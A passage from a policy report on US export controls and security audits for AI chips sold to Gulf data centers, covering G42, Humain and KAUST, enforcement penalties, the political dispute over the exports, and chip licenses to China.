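A real operator would need far more preparation. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a typical large program starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified production at scale. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the Diffusion Rule would have given data centers about a year to meet some of its security requirements. That deadline would have been tight even for a fast operator.

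Alvarez & Marsal put the cost in the "single-digit percent" of the total cost of owning and running the site. For the invented site, 1 percent of the chip bill alone would be about $9 million and 9 percent about $79 million, and the total cost of ownership is larger than the chip bill. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 a year per employee, $9 million would pay for more than 35 BIS staff. Most of the expense therefore probably comes from the operator's own controls, and adding government inspectors would cost little by comparison.

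### What G42 has disclosed

G42's baseline is its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of rules and technical controls for running American chips. G42 says it includes controls on physical and network access, staff screening, continuous logging, and separation of regulated systems from others. The controls are "aligned with" the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. This is a loose claim, because the catalog is long and lets organizations choose which controls to apply. Judging how secure a building is would require G42's list of selected controls and an assessor's findings on each.

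The company's description does not name an outside auditor. A G42 press release carried by Medianet (2025) called the RTE "approved" under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. After a meeting between the two governments in March 2026, the State Department said the RTE was already operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Alvarez & Marsal say that BIS has cited G42's framework as a model for future license conditions. These statements suggest that US officials have examined the system and broadly like it, but none of them includes a test result.

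G42 also plans a "common operating picture", which would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and what authorized use they serve. It would verify the chips' locations and use cryptography to track how customers use them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. If it works and BIS can see the raw data, it would do much of the quarterly reconciliation every day.

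It is unclear how much of this exists. In a November 2025 release, G42 said the chip licensing built on a common operating picture that the two countries had developed. Four months later, the State Department said G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" one. G42 may have meant a shared diplomatic understanding rather than a monitoring system. G42's own announcement mostly describes intentions. It promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators but doesn't say whether regulators would get direct access.

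G42 says it will operate its advanced American chips inside the RTE, which would include chips it buys without a license. This commitment matters because the July 2026 rule sets no security standard of its own. But for chips bought without a license, the public record shows a company promise and an unpublished agreement between governments, which is weaker than a license condition that BIS can enforce.

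### Humain, KAUST and ordinary certificates

Even less is public about Humain's security conditions. The Commerce Department did not describe them when it approved the company's chips in 2025, but it said BIS would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis." Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people who spoke to Bloomberg about the approvals also declined to describe the conditions. American export law generally restricts what BIS can publish about individual licenses, so the lack of detail doesn't show that the conditions are weak, but it does prevent outsiders from comparing Humain with G42.

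KAUST has published much more. Its *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024) sets rules for an older cluster and for the part of its Shaheen III supercomputer that uses ordinary processors. On the Shaheen III part, outside organizations must apply for access, each user files a separate application, and staff check every applicant against US government lists of restricted parties. Project leaders report on their work at least every three months. Staff disable accounts unused for more than 60 days. The rules ban military, national security and intelligence work.

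Chinese organizations and nationals are among those that may apply, subject to screening and any stricter license condition.

The newer part of Shaheen III has 2,800 Nvidia GH200s, each of which includes an H100. Users reach it through a virtual desktop, which can limit what they download, and KAUST restricts their access when they travel to arms-embargoed countries, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*. Anyone who wants more than 64 chips must justify the request. At the H100's score, 64 chips come to about 1 million TPP, or 8 percent of the November rule's limit for Chinese companies. About a dozen users with 64 chips each, all working for Chinese companies, would be needed to exceed that limit.

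This site also has an outside security consultant approved by the Commerce Department, Alvarez & Marsal itself. The firm credits part of the system's success to a KAUST committee that has reviewed computing projects since 2009. KAUST is a helpful but limited model, because a committee can read a proposal from every research group, whereas a cloud company sells to businesses that don't want to explain their plans. The hypothetical site above also has nearly 11 times as many chips as KAUST.

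Most large cloud companies also hold general security certificates. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a working system for managing information security, with yearly follow-up audits and renewal every three years. In a SOC 2 report, accountants assess whether a company's controls are well designed and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over several months. Both are useful evidence of baseline security. But an ISO auditor checks whether the company keeps an inventory of its equipment and has no reason to compare that inventory with Nvidia's shipping records.

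| Step | G42's RTE | Humain's 2025 approval | KAUST | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Public in outline | Exists, unpublished | Partly public | Yes, for general security |
| Inspection before use | Not public | Not public | Not public | No |
| Regular reconciliation | Planned tracking of location and use | Reports required, contents unpublished | Project reports every three months on the older part | Auditors sample the operator's own records |
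| Attack tests | Not public | Not public | Not public | Sometimes |
| Incident reports | Duty to tell BIS of violations, in documents CSIS saw | Not public | Not public | No duty to tell BIS |
| Re-approval | Approval expires in April 2027 | New license needed above the chip limit | Not public | Certificate renewal, regardless of expansion |

Attack testing is the largest gap in the public information. All three Gulf operators may run such tests, but outsiders have no evidence of whether a determined intruder could get into their systems.

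### Auditors and vendors with something to sell

An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. Alvarez & Marsal has several conflicts of interest. The firm cites KAUST's work as proof that outside consultants succeed, but it is KAUST's outside consultant. It also praises a G42 system that its own staff helped build, and recommends that the government make its type of work a permanent part of the rules. To its credit, it asks for accreditation and conflict-of-interest controls, and says it should have no special say in designing them.

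To keep auditors independent, BIS should choose them, and operators should pay for the audits through a common fund. Auditors could also be barred from selling advice to the companies they inspect and required to hand each site to another firm after a few years. BIS should repeat some of the checks itself, because auditors have good reason to count racks accurately if they know someone may recount them.

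Export controls already make limited use of outside testers. For certain chip sales to China, Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chips' performance. This is much easier than evaluating a data center, because the laboratory tests a chip against a published specification and has no contact with the customer.

Some evaluators could work at the site permanently. US bank supervisors keep resident examiners at large banks, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed staff at the AI developer Anthropic in October 2026. A resident at a large Gulf site would notice things a quarterly visitor would miss. But someone who spends years in one building may grow too friendly with its staff, so BIS would need to rotate the residents.

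Chipmakers and server makers can lose a sale by reporting a customer, so they should supply raw records to BIS and leave the judgment to others. The auditor should also compare the server maker's list with the chipmaker's, because prosecutors in the March 2026 case accuse a server maker's co-founder. With that check, a fraud would need help from inside both companies.

Each company will also want to know who pays if a chip disappears. Alvarez & Marsal want the rules to divide liability among the manufacturer, the system builder, the operator, the auditor and the host state. Without a clear division, each may assume another is responsible for the loading dock or the repair depot.

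### Trade secrets and host-state sovereignty

Usage records are valuable to competitors. A rival could pay an auditor well to learn, for example, that OpenAI had doubled its chip-hours in Abu Dhabi. The auditor should therefore examine the records on the premises and take away only totals and mismatches.

It is much harder to check what customers are doing, a problem Alvarez & Marsal call "only partially solved". An inspector can read a model's inputs and outputs, but this breaches the customer's confidentiality and perhaps Gulf data laws. Measuring the workload from outside reveals less. Confidential computing protects the customer's data, but the firm points out that the operator is still responsible for knowing whom it has let in. A legitimate customer may also serve others, including AI agents that pass work to one another through several services. A quarterly check of customers' owners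 wouldn't reveal those users.

Sovereignty is probably the hardest problem in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, Core42 and the UAE's Cyber Security Council agreed to develop a cloud for the government's Secret and Top-Secret work (The Datatech Times, *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU*, 2026). No government, including the United States, would let foreign inspectors read its classified job logs.

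Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem through managed access, in which the host may cover sensitive equipment while the inspector checks what the agreement requires. Core42 could keep classified work in separate halls. Inspectors would test chips before they went into these halls and later confirm from outside the racks that the count was still correct, but they could not tell what the chips were doing. That would make a classified hall the best place for a state to lend computing power to a restricted partner, so the United States might reasonably cap the number of chips in such halls.

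The UAE and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and seven other countries in November 2026, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The declaration is meant to strengthen efforts against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. Saudi Arabia did not sign. The declaration does not give inspectors the right to enter a building, but American negotiators can cite it as a public commitment when they ask for access.

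### Too few inspectors, and too much data in one place

Alvarez & Marsal regard staffing as the main constraint, because few specialists understand export law, AI security and cloud systems at once. A rough calculation supports this. If each 100 MW site needs six inspectors for two weeks every quarter, it requires 48 person-weeks of work a year, or about one full-time job. A 5 GW campus would then need roughly 50 people, about five times as many as BIS had stationed around the world in the early 2020s. Some would also have to wait for security clearances before they could use intelligence about customers.

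Private auditors could count the chips, leaving cleared officials to handle suspicious customers. The government could also save effort by inspecting small, low-risk sites less often. Alvarez & Marsal suggest using AI tools to screen users and review access logs, and some sites are already developing such tools. These should help with the volume of work, but someone still has to open the racks to check what is in them.

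The evidence itself could help an attacker. If a central file listed every advanced chip in the Gulf, with its building and customer, a smuggler could use it to find repair depots to bribe, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide whose models to steal. After the March 2026 strikes, the file's use in choosing missile targets is also a concern.

The parties can reduce this danger by keeping the records apart. BIS could hold serial numbers without rack positions, while the operator kept the positions and customer names. To make later tampering visible, the operator could send BIS a digital fingerprint of its full records every night. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that doesn't reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters a single entry. When the auditor arrives, the operator must produce files that match the fingerprints BIS has. The method can't expose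 an entry that was false from the start, so the auditor still has to compare the files with the chips.

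## What the United States can do when a check fails, and the dispute over exporting at all

An auditor can report missing chips, but only the US government and the site's suppliers can penalize the operator for losing them. BIS can't switch off or retrieve a chip in Abu Dhabi. Nearly all its penalties withhold something the operator still wants, so their timing matters as much as their severity.

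### From a warning to a country-wide penalty

| Response, mildest first | Effect on new supply | Effect on chips already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for correction | None, if the operator complies | They keep running while the operator fixes the problem |
| Withheld expansion | BIS delays or refuses the next delivery | None |
| Loss of approved status in the UAE | Each delivery needs a license | None |
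| Refusal of parts and software updates | No spares or new software | They slowly fail and become easier to hack |
| Fines and prosecution | None directly | They keep running, unless a settlement requires otherwise |
| Entity List | Anything under US export rules needs a license, which BIS often refuses | They lose American parts and support |
| Country-wide measures | Could affect every buyer in the country | They keep running, but innocent operators may also lose supplies |

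A demand for correction is an appropriate response to most problems an audit is likely to find, such as a mislabeled tray or a late report. BIS has not published which penalties apply to which failures. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule.

BIS can easily withhold an expansion in Saudi Arabia by delaying Humain's next license application. G42 has no application to delay, so to stop a delivery before April 2027, BIS would have to amend its list of approved entities or write directly to Nvidia and the server makers. It could do either quickly, because export control rules are exempt from the usual notice and comment period. Goods already in transit might still arrive. The November rule, for example, gave some of these shipments a 30-day grace period, as Morrison Foerster notes.

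Refusing spare parts works slowly. Suppose chips fail at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3 and a quarter of the faults require a replacement chip. A site with 35,000 chips and no spares would lose about 800 a year, or 2.3 percent, and would still have about 93 percent after three years. Refusing software updates does harm sooner, but it would also expose any American developer with model weights at the site to a greater risk of theft, because updates fix security flaws.

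Export law also restricts what people can do with a chip after it has been diverted. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from dealing with a controlled item when they know that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. This can cover storing, repairing or using the chip. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS's May 2026 reprieve for existing data centers covered servicing as well as use. BIS would hardly have needed to grant it if installed chips were beyond its legal reach. In practice, though, the prohibition depends on compliance by people who fear American penalties, such as a server maker's repair staff.

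A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. For the earlier shipment of 14 racks worth $29 million, the fine could reach $58 million, which a state-backed company could easily afford. Prison is a stronger threat to individuals, but the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and two of the men charged in the Super Micro case are fugitives.

The Entity List is much harsher, partly because a listing removes most license exceptions for any transaction in which the company takes part (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). BIS uses the list against UAE companies fairly routinely. *Additions to the Entity List* (BIS, 2025), for example, added 29 entries in October 2025, one of them in the UAE. Listing G42 would be a far bigger step, because it would also stop Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco from freely supplying a project in which they are partners.

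The closest precedent for cutting off a large state-linked company is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying it, after finding that it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million in escrow and a compliance team that BIS chose. A data center would survive such a ban for much longer, because an AI cluster can run for years on the chips it has, while ZTE needed new American parts for every phone it built.

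The November 2026 rule contains the broadest threats. The Commerce Department said it would monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, and a lower status in the export control system. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary doesn't explain how officials would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that has failed to notice it.

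For the UAE, a lower status could mean a return to group D:4, which would bring back restrictions on American support for its drone programs while it faces attacks from Iran. New license requirements would affect Microsoft and Amazon as well as Core42. BIS's earlier threat to create a special group for diversion risks had mixed results. The UAE passed an export control law in 2007, but the law didn't stop its traders from supplying Russia after 2022.

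### Leverage before and after the chips arrive

When Stargate UAE's first 200 MW is running, G42 will still be waiting for four-fifths of the cluster's chips. Losing those chips would hurt the company far more than a fine would. Humain is in a similar position, since 21,000 of the 27,000 chips in its October deal are not due before mid-2027.

The United States has less leverage over an operator once its site is full, though the operator still needs spares and its American tenants could leave. The operator will also need newer chips within a few years if it wants to sell leading-edge computing, so some of the leverage returns with each upgrade. But an operator that only wanted to keep one large model running could go a long time without upgrading. BIS can preserve its leverage over Humain by licensing chips in batches and holding back each batch until the previous one passes an audit. The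 July rule removed that option for G42 by lifting the cap on its purchases.

The April 2027 expiry of G42's and Core42's approval restores some of this leverage, because Washington can stop the flow of chips without accusing an ally of anything. The date also gives both companies a reason to take as many chips as they can beforehand, although tight supply and unfinished halls will limit the number. If BIS renews the approval without an end date, as it approved the eight American companies, it will lose that leverage.

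TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes a series of concessions that each won G42 a temporary permission. The article argues that American ownership would turn "a licence into a property right". That is probably an overstatement, because BIS could remove an American-owned G42 from the list just as easily. American ownership would put more of G42's assets and executives within reach of US courts, which would make fines and prosecution more credible. It would also give G42 more American shareholders with a reason to lobby against any penalty. Its current ones include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

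The July rule in the Federal Register gives several reasons why a president might hesitate to punish the UAE. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status only India held when the UAE received it in 2024. BIS says the UAE played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran, and is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. BIS values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion in all. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Any penalty severe enough to worry Abu Dhabi would therefore have opponents in the Pentagon and in American industry. Washington will probably keep using the Entity List against small traders and settle problems with G42 in private.

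### Why the administration wants to sell

Supporters of the exports see the Gulf's dependence on American suppliers as a benefit in itself. David Sacks argued in 2025 that the deals would "cement American technology as the global standard" before competitors caught up, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. He added that American cloud companies would own and operate the vast majority of the computing in the UAE. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, also describes the partnerships as a way to build the Gulf's digital infrastructure on American rather than Chinese technology.

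Leber and colleagues doubt that the Gulf states will stay so dependent. They point out that MGX recently expanded its investment in a Paris data center anchored by the French AI company Mistral, and that Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company. They think both moves suggest an interest in options outside the American and Chinese systems. But the Paris project is weak evidence of that, because Nvidia is a partner.

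Sales are another motive. Freifeld (2026) noted in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the July rule creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies. At the $29,000 per chip implied by the 2025 approvals, the 600,000 chips that Humain has said it wants would cost about $17 billion.

Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, disputes the economic case. He wrote that the July rule worsens an "already severe chip shortage" and slows American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sold to Abu Dhabi is one an American company can't buy, and Nvidia earns about the same either way.

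The administration answers this objection by pointing to matching investment. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that, under the 2025 agreement, the UAE committed to build or finance US data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. That would bring the United States buildings, power equipment and jobs, but it wouldn't produce more chips. McGuire's objection therefore holds as long as chips are the main bottleneck, and weakens if power or buildings become scarcer than chips.

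The Commerce Department also presents the July rule as recognition of the UAE's help against Iran. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials approached the White House directly after the war began and cited India's trade benefits as an example. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that being a great partner in the war doesn't mean the Emiratis can "keep a data center secure".

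Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, takes the opposite view, that the UAE's new status makes AI more secure. His company's monitoring plans could support that claim if outsiders could test them.

### Whether Huawei could take over

The administration has also argued that if the United States doesn't sell chips to the Gulf, China will. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* found in 2025 that China did not appear able to export chips in anything like American quantities. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* made the same point about the quality of Chinese chips, and attributed both shortfalls to export controls on chipmaking tools.

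A rough calculation for 2026 supports them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A GB300 does roughly three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a 910C.

| Gulf purchase to replace | Blackwell chips | Ascend 910Cs needed | Share of Huawei's planned 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's 2025 approval | 35,000 | 105,000 | 18% |
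| First 200 MW in Abu Dhabi | 60,000–86,000 | 180,000–258,000 | 30–43% |
| All of Stargate UAE (1 GW) | 310,000–430,000 | 930,000–1,290,000 | 155–215% |

Huawei would have to take these chips from Chinese customers who are already short of them. The site would also need more electricity to do the same work, although that matters less in the Gulf than almost anywhere else. Newer Huawei chips would reduce the number needed, so the table's figures may be too high within a few years.

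Buyers also have a legal reason for caution. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate General Prohibition 10, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. A company that installed them would risk losing its Nvidia supply.

Huawei could still sell the Gulf a few thousand chips for government systems that Abu Dhabi or Riyadh wanted to keep out of American reach. Those chips would be a useful hedge for the buyer, but they would not fill a gigawatt campus, and Lawfare reported that G42's long-term ambition is 300 to 500 GW of AI infrastructure worldwide. While chips are scarce, Gulf buyers also need Nvidia more than it needs them, so the threat to turn to Huawei is a weak reason to drop security conditions.

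### What critics think the United States gave away

McGuire expects the UAE to become "the first real competitor to the United States and its hyperscalers" and "a back door for China". The first could happen without anyone breaking a rule, because a foreign government will have legal authority over one of the world's largest AI clusters even if no chips are diverted. In 2025 an unnamed American official suggested that the deal could put the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 in the UAE. Sacks replies that American companies will run most of the machines. That arrangement reduces the risk of everyday misuse, but it wouldn't help much if the UAE ordered the operators out. The 2029 forecast is also doubtful, because G42 had completed buildings for only 200 MW by December 2026.

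Leber and colleagues are more concerned about the loss of the security conditions in G42's earlier licenses. In August 2026, they warned that this loss also removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to UAE data centers. The November rule has since restored a limit on large rentals, but their broader complaint still applies because BIS has not published replacements for the other conditions.

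By their account, the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The administration can point to the matching investment, the UAE's military help and the reported promise that G42 will become mostly American-owned. But the investment commitment dates from 2025, and G42's ownership has not yet changed. The San Francisco Declaration is a newer commitment, but it gives inspectors no access.

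Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the UAE's status. Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek it. They also think a new administration could reverse the decision. It could stop further deliveries, but by then the UAE might have several hundred thousand chips.

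### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

Some critics suspect that private money influenced the policy. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both G42 and MGX, which invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. MGX paid with USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar) from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family. A stablecoin's issuer receives a dollar for each token, usually puts the money in safe investments such as Treasury bills, and keeps the interest.

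The Senate Banking Committee minority's staff report cites a Bloomberg estimate that $2 billion of USD1 would earn $80 million a year in interest at a 4 percent return, and that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it. In a separate deal, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial shortly before Trump returned to office.

When BIS issued the July 2026 rule and promised to review MGX's license applications favorably, Senator Elizabeth Warren called it a "corrupt deal". Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million from the sale of the 49 percent stake, and she asked Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

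The White House denies any conflict of interest. At a hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said that the charge depends on the UAE having obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He called that untrue, because the United States wants to export AI chips. That explains why Washington would sell to the UAE at all, but Helberg spoke five months before the July rule, so he could not address why the UAE then got better terms than Israel or Saudi Arabia. The war could explain those terms without any conflict of interest.

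ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, says that nothing in the rule shows that the financial dealings influenced it. That is weak evidence either way, since officials are unlikely to record such an influence in a regulation. MGX also got less than G42 did, because it still needs a license for every shipment. The financial ties are well documented, but nobody has shown that they changed the policy. They still make future enforcement harder to trust. If BIS were lenient with G42 after a failed audit, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the agency had judged the evidence fairly or protected a business partner of the president's family.

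### Policing the Gulf while selling to China

On November 19, 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published confidential records of licenses to sell AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). American companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips over six months, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter of them.

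Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The department added some of the recipients to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

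Given these numbers, the policing of the Gulf looks odd. In six months, BIS approved more than six times as many chips for China as were smuggled there in all of 2024, by Grunewald and Fist's median estimate. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, they would total about 2.4 billion TPP, roughly 200 times what a Gulf data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license.

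The comparison has limits. The records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many arrived. The chips are also weaker than a GB300, which scores 60,000 TPP. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review only to chips scoring below 21,000. Three days before the records came out, the chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP said that America's "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. That was accurate for Blackwell chips but could easily have misled anyone who didn't know about the H200 sales.

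A licensed sale also gives Washington some control that smuggling doesn't. BIS knows the buyer, can cap the total and can refuse the next application. Smugglers can supply anyone, including the missile-component business that the Justice Department links to Sam Shao. But a license protects against military use only if BIS judges the buyers well, and four of them are on the Defense Department's list, which raises doubts about BIS's judgment.

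Policing diversion therefore still makes sense for Blackwell and newer chips, which make up most of what the Gulf is now buying. The case is weaker for the H100s and H200s that Gulf owners will soon start to retire, at least when the likely buyer is a Chinese company that could get a license anyway.

The sales also complicate enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s to China adds to the country's supply of high-end chips and also creates ambiguity. An H200 in a Shenzhen data center used to be strong evidence of a violation, but an investigator now has to match its serial number to a license before knowing whether anyone broke the law.
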